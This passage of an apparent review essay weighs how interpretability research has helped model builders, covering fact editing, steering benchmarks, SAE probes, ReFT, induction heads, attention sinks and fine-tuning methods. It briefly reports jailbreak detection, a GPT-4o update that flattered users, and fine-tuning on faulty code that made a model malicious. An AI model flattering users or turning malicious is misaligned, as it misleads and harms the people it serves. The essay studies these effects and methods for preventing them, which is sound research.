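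In the same study, the layer edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing result for the edited fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

The two papers' average results are compatible. Meng and colleagues had found that edits worked best, on average, in roughly the layers where tracing effects were strongest on average. Hase and colleagues showed that this pattern is almost no help in choosing where to edit an individual fact. Many of the facts they tested seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet ROME could still change them. It scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last.

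"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit at one layer can override what several others have added to the residual stream. As the paper puts it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The researchers also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, with much the same result. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the same noisy prompts that tracing uses, but even then it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation in edit success.

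Tracing helped identify which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. The experiments covered only short factual statements in fairly small models. Even so, a builder choosing a layer would do better to try a few on sample facts and keep the best than to use tracing.

### Editing more than one fact

Real corrections tend to come in large numbers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) increased the number of edits from 100 to 800. ROME struggled at 100 edits and then stopped working, with every measure approaching zero. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT also gave wrong answers to unrelated prompts. The paper's own method, which chooses individual neurons, kept working as the number of edits grew, though less well than on single facts. Finer localisation may therefore reduce side effects, even if layer-level tracing does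 not help to choose a layer.

Fine-tuning also edits models better than its reputation suggested. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that researchers had been fine-tuning on one fact until the model learned it, then moving to the next. Training on each new fact could damage what the model had learned earlier. Ordinary training goes through all the examples in small batches, several times. When Yang and colleagues trained this way and chose more carefully which weights to train, fine-tuning beat the leading editing methods by large margins.

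For several years, then, the comparison on many facts was unfair to the method that builders already used. This does not affect ROME's result on single facts, where there is no next fact to cause interference.

### AxBench

Steering could be useful more widely than editing facts, but until 2025 researchers mostly tested it on small sets of tasks and against few other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods in the same way on two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

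AxBench took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 answers that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary ones. The methods that needed training data were trained on these answers. Each method was then used to steer Gemma towards the concept while Gemma followed everyday instructions. If the concept was the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asked for a recipe, a good answer would give a usable recipe that mentioned the bridge.

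A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is again a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that praises the bridge but ignores the recipe scores 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 settings on half the instructions and scored the best setting on the other half.

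AxBench also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
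| LoRA (fine-tuning a small addition to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A direction that shows when a concept is present may not make the model write about that concept. The linear probe was excellent at detecting concepts but nearly useless for steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick a better SAE feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

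Prompting also improved the most with a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE score barely changed. Prompting's lead is probably wider on today's much stronger models, because they follow instructions better.

The SAEs were at a disadvantage because their concept labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the poor result. Prompting also had an advantage, because Gemma's developers had trained it to follow prompts but had not trained it to respond to steering. Anyone building with Gemma gets the benefit of that training too, however. A stronger argument for steering is that users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. AxBench used ordinary requests, so it doesn't show whether steering would resist such attempts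 better than prompting.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing SAEs on a different practical task. They had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether it had been useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to explain something as difficult as deception, SAEs should already help with some task that people outside the field care about.

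The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, using jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

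An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may latch on to accidental clues in the training data. The team hoped that a probe limited to a few SAE features would have to rely on the real concept, and would therefore cope better with new jailbreaks. The opposite happened:

- The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A probe using one SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
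- A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts.
- Further training of the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had apparently lost information about harmful intent.

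SAEs did help to clean the data. Their features showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. They added in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes did not consistently beat the alternatives in difficult conditions.

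Smith and colleagues then gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Nanda, the team's leader, said the harmful-request experiment was only one reason, because other attempts at practical tasks had also failed and the successes seemed contrived.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs because even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise much better to new data. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, which is not mainly a claim about SAEs. Marks also doubted that a probe used only as a classifier counts as interpretability, since nobody tries to understand the direction it finds. On that view, the probe's success is bad news for interpretability as a whole. Whether a probe counts as interpretability matters little to someone building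 a model, and a probe takes little compute.

### Which features steer?

Since AxBench, several groups have investigated why SAE features steer so badly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes this to how researchers choose the features. They usually look at the texts that activate a feature, which shows what it responds to but not how it affects the model's output. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". Turning it up at first produced nothing unusual, then made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if "primary" had been the previous word. By contrast, turning up a feature for hair in a later layer made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

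They proposed an output score to find features of the second kind. To compute it, they run the model once on a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly. The score is high if the words associated with the feature become much more probable. They then repeated AxBench on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, using only features that scored above a threshold.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
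|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues ran it, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Part of the improvement over AxBench was present before any filtering, especially at layer 31. Each AxBench concept belongs to a feature, so filtering out the weak features also removes their concepts from the average. The filter therefore doesn't help a builder who needs one of those concepts.

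Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got still better results by improving the labels. They matched SAE features to the tags people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. For several sites, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, although prompting still worked better. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that bad labels had caused much of the features' earlier poor performance.

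Steering with features took far more effort than prompting, though. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths, or 400 per feature, to find the right setting, while the prompts needed no such search. They consider steering more useful for research than for production because they see it as "controlled damage" to the model.

Two other papers try to reduce that search. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. An SAE often splits one concept among several features, and adding similar features to the set improves steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predict from the SAE's weights alone which features will be hard to steer with. Their predictions are better than chance but weaker in deep layers.

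Anthropic's interpretability team looked instead at what a feature connects to. In a preliminary May note, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features for "green" that looked almost identical by the usual measures. When they asked a model the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature fed into later features for the colour codes used in web pages. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

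The language model Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in ten groups of three to five similar features by how likely each was to steer. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would score 0.5. Opus 4.7 scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when the later connections were added. The added information helped, but the result was still closer to random guessing than to a perfect score, so a builder would still have to try the features.

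### ReFT, a method builders can use like any other

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is the best example of a general tool that came out of interpretability research. *ReFT* (2024) starts from a more precise kind of activation patching. Ordinary patching replaces a whole activation $b$ with one from another run, $s$. The refined version replaces only the part that lies along a few chosen directions, the rows of a matrix $R$:

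$$b + R^{\top}(Rs - Rb)$$

Researchers use this to test whether those directions carry a particular concept. The paper's main method, LoReFT, keeps the same formula but has no second run to copy from. It learns what to put there:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and $b$ is now a list of learned numbers. Training sets $R$, $W$ and $b$ but leaves the model's own weights fixed. Suppose $h$ is (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), $R$ contains the single direction (1, 0, 0), and $Wh + b$ is 0.8. LoReFT then changes the activation to (0.8, 0.7, 0.2). Unlike a steering vector, which adds the same amount every time, LoReFT can set a different value for each input.

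LoReFT is most naturally compared with LoRA, which also freezes the model and trains a small addition to selected weight matrices. LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. For activations of size $d$ and $r$ directions, each LoReFT edit needs $2rd + r$ parameters, or 32,772 when $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 4$. A rank-4 LoRA addition to one $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix needs 32,768, so the saving must come mainly from making fewer edits or using fewer directions.

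The experiments in *ReFT* used RoBERTa and several Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The paper reports the best results among lightweight fine-tuning methods on commonsense questions, instruction-following and language understanding, but not on the four arithmetic tasks it also tried. AxBench later gave LoReFT 0.741 for steering and LoRA 0.615, though AxBench and *ReFT* come from the same Stanford group. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also treats LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench.

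Builders could easily try LoReFT because the researchers released a library, pyreft, and designed the method as a direct replacement for LoRA. But LoReFT has to edit activations every time the model runs, which brings back the problem of hooks in fast serving software. LoRA avoids this because a builder can merge its addition into the weights, after which the model runs exactly as fast as before. LoReFT edits a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the extra computation does not grow with prompt length.

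The form of LoReFT's edit came from interpretability research, but builders can use it without knowing what the directions it edits mean. They choose the layers and tokens by testing several options on held-out examples, as they would choose a learning rate. Orgad and colleagues reasonably count ReFT among the field's concrete and validated successes, since it shows that research on model internals can lead to a better training tool.

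### Potts's reply to the sceptics

Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, thinks people who dismiss interpretability define it too narrowly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he disputes the criticism that the field only analyses models. He argues that its best techniques are usually ones that can improve a model directly, and that anyone who says the improvement doesn't count as "interpretability" is only arguing about a word.

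One of Potts's examples dates from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image mattered to a network and used it to find a leading image classifier. Another is better steering through causal abstraction, the line of research that led to ReFT. Several others concern architecture. Potts also responds to people who cite the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that scaling up simple methods beats building in human knowledge. Potts thinks interpretability need not conflict with this argument, because studying a network can reveal a simple change that scales well.

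Potts's reply rebuts the claim that analysis never improves models. It is a weaker defence of circuits and SAEs, because Potts also counts informal studies of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, and most good engineers already do such studies. Zhang and colleagues are similarly hopeful and list over 200 papers on improving models by working on their internals, but the number of papers doesn't show how often those methods work better than prompting.

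In 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes through ordinary investigation, and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. Potts says that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing for now, while investing in interpretability for the long term.

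### Which method suits which job?

| Job | What the comparisons favour |
|---|---|
| Correct one fact | ROME over simple fine-tuning, with some loss of fluency |
| Correct many facts | Fine-tuning in ordinary batches |
| Make a model write about a topic | Prompting, then fine-tuning |
| Adapt a model while training very few numbers | LoReFT on several kinds of task, but not clearly on arithmetic |
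| Detect a known property from labelled examples | A linear probe |
| Look for unexpected patterns in data | SAEs can help, but simpler methods often match them |

Most of these tests begin with a concept that somebody has already named and can illustrate with examples. That suits prompts, fine-tuning and probes, because people using these methods have to specify what to look for. Marks thinks interpretability has its best chance where such examples are hard to get. For instance, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may learn to use gender as a clue. If nearly all the nurses in the data are women and nearly all the professors are men, more training on those data won't teach the classifier to separate gender from profession.

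Marks and colleagues found the features that represented gender and removed them, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Few other methods could work without such examples. But someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected. Another researcher doubted that people building models would often lack such examples, and suggested that anyone willing to spend months on interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data.

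## Has interpretability changed the architecture of models?

A better architecture improves every model trained with it, whereas editing changes one finished model. Orgad and colleagues observe that architectures now improve largely by trial and error, and hope that interpretability can narrow down which changes are worth trying. The two findings that have come closest to doing that are about attention heads that continue repeated patterns and heads that put most of their attention on the first token of a text.

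### How induction heads continue a pattern

Induction heads are the heads that supply "Sally" when a text repeats "Aunt". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how each one works together with a second head. In the sequence "red 7 blue 4 red", the pair predicts "7" in three steps:

1. At every token, a previous token head copies in information about the token just before. The position of "7" now carries a record that "red" preceded it.
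2. At the final "red", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position whose record matches the current token, and finds "7".
3. The induction head copies "7", which becomes a more likely next token.

Induction heads follow a rule rather than memorized token pairs, so they work even on random tokens. They need two layers because they use the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

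Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In the transformers they studied, it appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of in-context learning shifted to match. *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution* notes that one such change, smeared keys, makes induction heads possible even in a one-layer transformer. Research on induction heads therefore led to an architecture change almost immediately, but the purpose of the change was to test a theory. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most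 in-context learning was only correlational.

### A layer designed around the task

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model (SSM) instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. For each new input $u_i$, it updates the summary $x_i$ and computes an output $y_i$:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

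In 2022, state space models were much worse than transformers at predicting language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why with two small tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to do such tasks explains most in-context learning. In the induction task, a model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2".

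Existing SSMs did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't reliably recall what followed a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They designed a layer called H3 to do both. One SSM in the layer keeps the most recent tokens in order. The layer compares tokens by multiplying that SSM's output by another signal from the input. A second SSM stores information for use in the rest of the text.

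| Model | Induction task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier SSM) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier SSM) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The accuracies come from two-layer models, and the perplexities come from models with about 125 million parameters.

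H3 is the clearest case of a mechanistic finding that shaped a new component. The researchers used a task from work on transformers' internals to diagnose a weakness, designed a layer to fix it, and got better language modelling. But performance on such tasks is only a rough guide to language modelling, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both of the paper's diagnostic tasks and still had lower perplexity.

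Adding ordinary attention also removed most of H3's advantage. With two attention layers each, an H3 model reached 19.6, better than the transformer, and a Gated State Spaces model reached 19.8. A builder who knew nothing about induction heads could have got nearly the same result by adding some attention.

### When the test was too easy

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models of various designs on the same data and found that the best attention-free models were up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than transformers. They were checking whether H3 and its successor Hyena could match attention, which some researchers believed because both models solved associative recall almost perfectly.

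Arora and colleagues then looked at which tokens caused the gap. They picked out tokens that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text, leaving out pairs common enough to have been memorised in training. These made up only 6.4 per cent of all tokens but on average accounted for 82 per cent of the gap. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

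Models that had passed the recall test were failing at recall in real text, which requires many recalls at varying distances. Each test sequence had only one question, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. In the researchers' harder version, the model receives "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and must then give the values of A, C, F, E and B. Two-layer attention models with 64 numbers per token solved it at every length tried, while the attention-free models needed more numbers per token as the sequences grew.

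The cause was that these models mix tokens with convolutions, which weight an earlier token by its distance and not by what it is. A filter that retrieves the token ten places back misses an answer nine places back. To test this explanation, Arora and colleagues added attention in different ways to three layers of BaseConv, a simple convolutional model.

| Model, about 360 million parameters | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, recall tokens |
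|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| BaseConv with attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| BaseConv with attention at repeated tokens only | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| BaseConv with full attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 |

Attention closed most of the gap when applied at repeated tokens, but made the model worse when applied at random ones. This control makes the explanation much more convincing, because it shows that attention helps where the model needs to recall something. Full attention in three layers worked best, and beat the transformer while using 18 per cent less computation.

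Arora and colleagues say they build on mechanistic interpretability, but they didn't need to find any circuits. They found the problem by sorting a model's errors, which any builder can do. Associative recall is also much older than mechanistic interpretability, though research on induction heads gave designers a new reason to care about it. Arora and colleagues trace the task to psychological models of memory and to neural network research from 1969, and people had tested recurrent networks on versions of it since at least 2014.

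### Did induction heads lead to Mamba?

Mamba, a state space model from 2023, is the best-known alternative to the transformer. Orgad and colleagues cite it as an example of interpretability shaping later models, and claim that induction heads directly influenced its "selective state updates".

There is some support for this in what Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, wrote themselves. They say that they built on intuition from two tasks, selective copying and induction heads. In selective copying, a model has to remember 16 tokens scattered at random among thousands of noise tokens. Earlier SSMs apply the same update to every token, so they cannot choose to keep one and ignore another. Mamba's solution is to make parts of the update depend on the input. In the simplest case, this becomes

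$$g_t = \sigma(\text{Linear}(x_t)), \qquad h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ is the summary and $g_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1. If the summary is 5 and a noise token arrives with the value 9, a gate of 0 keeps the summary at 5. If the token were instead worth remembering, a gate of 1 would replace the summary with 9.

This is the gate of a classical recurrent network, and Gu and Dao say that their exact choices came from that connection. They also describe selection as a natural idea that others had tried in special cases. The main obstacle was speed, because input-dependent updates rule out the fast convolutions that earlier SSMs used. Their solution, an algorithm that keeps the large intermediate summary in the GPU's fastest memory, did not draw on interpretability.

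The experiments also suggest that selective copying was the more revealing task. Replacing the fixed update with the selective one raised accuracy on that task from 18.3 to 97.0 per cent. On the induction task, H3, Hyena and attention all matched Mamba's 100 per cent accuracy at the trained length of 256 tokens. The models differed only on longer sequences, where Mamba remained perfect up to about a million tokens, while none of the others stayed accurate beyond twice the trained length.

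"Directly influenced" is therefore a little strong. Induction heads provided one of Mamba's two motivating tasks and a useful test of how well it handled longer texts. They also influenced it indirectly through H3, which Tri Dao had worked on and whose basic block Mamba simplifies. But the selective update came from older work on recurrent networks, and Gu and Dao found that it made their models markedly worse at modelling raw audio.

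### Screening designs in minutes

*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) turned such tasks into a procedure for choosing architectures, called MAD. It has six tests: three kinds of recall, selective copying, memorisation and compression. The compression test is based on an interpretability finding that early layers often gather information from several tokens into one, and MLP layers then decode it. Each test takes minutes of training on a two-block model.

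Poli and colleagues tested 21 designs, then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, to check whether the test scores predicted language model performance. Designs that alternate different kinds of layer scored 8.1 per cent higher on average than those that repeat one kind. The new designs had up to 20 per cent lower perplexity than the best existing ones for the same amount of computation. Among improved versions of one architecture, those with higher scores had lower perplexity at every amount of computation.

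That could save a builder a lot of money, but the relationship was noisier between different families of architecture, where a builder most needs help. Scores on the memorisation test hardly varied, so the test predicted nothing. The team could not work out from the tests alone how much attention to include, so they trained language models with different mixtures and arrived at about a quarter of the layers. Hybrids such as Olmo Hybrid have since become common.

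### Why so much attention goes to the first token

A function called softmax turns an attention head's raw scores into weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A head's attention weights are always positive and add up to 1, so it cannot give zero attention to everything. This is a problem for a head that detects repeated names when the text has no names. If it gives each of three irrelevant tokens a score of 0, they each get a third of the attention, and the head adds an average of irrelevant information to the residual stream.

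Models learn a way around this during training. If the head gives the first token of the text a score of 5, that token gets 98 per cent of the attention and the three others get 0.7 per cent each. As long as the first token contributes little to the output, the head then has little effect. The first token works well for this because every later token can attend to it. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They found that heads in Llama-2-7B attended heavily to the first token in every layer after the first two.

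They were trying to limit the memory that models need for long conversations. To avoid repeating work, a model that generates text keeps a cache of numbers for every earlier token, and this cache eventually becomes too large. The obvious solution is to keep only the latest tokens, but this made models collapse as soon as the first tokens dropped out. In the example above, losing the first token raises the weight of each remaining token from 0.7 per cent to 33 per cent, though none of them has become more relevant.

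On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered this to 5.40. To check whether the meaning of those four tokens mattered, the researchers replaced them with line breaks, and the perplexity was 5.60. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens in the cache along with the recent ones. It needs no retraining, worked on texts of more than 4 million tokens, and was up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the recent tokens at every step. But it doesn't give the model access to tokens dropped from the cache.

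Xiao and colleagues also predicted that a model would need only one sink if every training text began with the same special token. They tested this by training small models with 160 million parameters. The model with the special token reached a perplexity of 18.01 when it kept that token and the latest 1,023. An ordinary model that kept one initial token reached 18.49, and needed several initial tokens to get down to 18.05. An explanation of what heads were doing led to a specific change in training, which worked as predicted.

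### Learned sinks and gates

A builder can also put the sink into the softmax itself, by giving each head a learned number $b$ that takes up attention without adding any information. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as ordinary attention followed by a gate:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \alpha_t \cdot \sigma\Big(\log \sum_j e^{s_j} - b\Big)$$

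With $b = 5$ and three tokens that score 0, the gate is 0.02 and the head contributes almost nothing. If one of the tokens scores 8 instead, the gate rises to 0.95. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in 2025, have a learned sink of this kind in every head. It is hard to say how much the sink helps them, because the benchmark results in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compare two sizes of model at three levels of reasoning effort and don't include a version without it.

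There is much better evidence on a related change from Alibaba's Qwen team, which later used it in its Qwen3-Next models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways to add gates to attention. The best was to multiply each head's output by a gate computed from the current token's activation. In code, it takes one extra small layer and a line such as this:

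```python
heads = heads * torch.sigmoid(gate(x))
```

The next table gives results for a model with 15 billion parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports the sink figure for the shared gate.

| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| 16 more query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | – |
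| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | – |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | – |
| A gate for every number in each head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| The same, but shared between heads | 201 million | 5.801 | 30.1% |

Adding one gate per head improved the model more than adding hundreds of millions of parameters in extra heads or experts. In the experiments on smaller models, gates also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and no gates failed to train, while the gated version did better than it had at a lower rate. The gates added less than 2 per cent to the running time.

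The models' improvement does not seem to come from removing the sink. The shared gate left much of the sink in place and still produced 85 per cent of the improvement in perplexity. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates nearly eliminated sinks in other models but barely changed perplexity. Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. The gate adds a non-linear step between two matrix multiplications that would otherwise collapse into one, and it can block information that is irrelevant to each token.

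Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. After both models were extended beyond their training length of 4,096 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-text skills, and the ordinary one scored 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that this evidence stops at 128,000 tokens and that the models tested differ from the ones that companies now deploy.

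Interpretability has been more useful for explaining why some gates work and others don't. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that a gate removes attention sinks if it depends on the current activation, but fails if it is fixed or depends only on the token's identity or position. This fits the softmax explanation of sinks, in which a head needs to switch off on some inputs and not others.

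### Findings small enough to use

Induction heads and attention sinks are simpler to describe, more widespread and easier to test than most circuits. Each can be described in one sentence, unlike the circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in dozens of transformers, and Xiao and colleagues found sinks in Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia, so a builder could expect the next model to have them too. Builders turned recall into a test that takes minutes, and they implemented the sink as an extra token or a line of code. They could then judge the result by perplexity, as they judge other changes, without having to trust the explanation.

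Both findings also concern a built-in property of attention. Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, whatever the training data, so changing the formula changes every head. Ordinary training settings also affect sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that higher learning rates and strong weight decay produce stronger sinks, so builders had been adjusting sinks for years without meaning to.

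### Were the explanations only added afterwards?

A sceptic could say that these changes came from ordinary trial and error and that people explained them later. The Qwen gate is the best evidence for this view. Qiu and colleagues noticed that gates were common and poorly understood, tried them in five positions, and kept the one with the best scores. They report the disappearance of the sink as an effect of the gate, not as their original aim. Gates date back to recurrent networks of the 1990s.

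Even the sink was only partly a discovery of interpretability. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers working on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, had made a similar observation. That observation had already led someone to propose adding 1 to the softmax's denominator, which is the same as the learned sink with $b$ fixed at 0. The improvements that made Cammarata's image model more readable also came from ordinary engineering.

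But the sceptic's account doesn't fit H3, whose designers chose the task and then built a layer to solve it. Nor does it fit the special sink token, because Xiao and colleagues explained why the token should work before they trained a model with it. An explanation that comes after one design can also guide the next. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the gate expressly to reduce attention sinks, and *ZetaGPT* (2026) gives the same reason, along with making attention more selective.

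Interpretability seems to have helped people decide what to test and what to fix, while most of the parts they used came from elsewhere. It can also lead them to overlook useful design changes. When Poli and colleagues designed MAD, they left out the choice and placement of non-linear steps within a layer because they considered these less important than the kinds of layer and their arrangement. A year later, the Qwen team found its gate by comparing changes of that kind. In that comparison, they trained each 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens.

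## Can interpretability guide training?

A new architecture affects how well a model learns from all its data. Builders also want to control what a model learns from a particular dataset, because it usually learns more than anyone intended. For instance, Owain Evans and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on faulty code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Researchers have tried to prevent such side effects by changing the activations, the gradient or the reward during training.

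### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Researchers first find a direction in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they subtract the part of each activation that lies along that direction:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. If $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $x = (1, 0.5, 0.2)$, then $x \cdot v = 1$, and the later layers receive $(0.4, -0.3, 0.2)$. Training computes the loss and gradient with the concept removed at that point, so it is less likely to make the network rely on the concept. The researchers stop subtracting the component along $v$ once training ends.

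Neel Nanda, who worked on the method, says in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that it "seems to somewhat work". He points out that gradient descent generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. A model can fit examples of faulty code by learning to write faulty code or by becoming malicious in general, so the block only has to make malice harder to learn than writing faulty code, not impossible.

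*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a controlled test of a similar method. The researchers fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a small language model for medical text, while blocking selected SAE features in layer 11. Blocking features that reflected accidental patterns in the data improved both of their measures of prediction quality, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made both worse. The benefit therefore depended on choosing the right features, which required interpreting them correctly.

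### Adding a trait to prevent it

Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted concept during training. The method comes from work by Chen, Arditi and colleagues on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as flattery or malice. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed a vector for malice from the model's average activations over malicious and decent answers. They then fine-tuned the model on malicious answers to ordinary questions while adding twice the vector to the output of layer 20 at every token, and removed the vector after training.

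A simplified example shows why steering a model toward malice during training can keep it from learning malice. Suppose that fitting the malicious answers requires a reading of 5 along the malice direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training would raise the model's own reading to 5. If steering adds 4, the model already fits the answers, so training leaves its own reading at 1. If steering adds 6, training lowers its own reading to −1.

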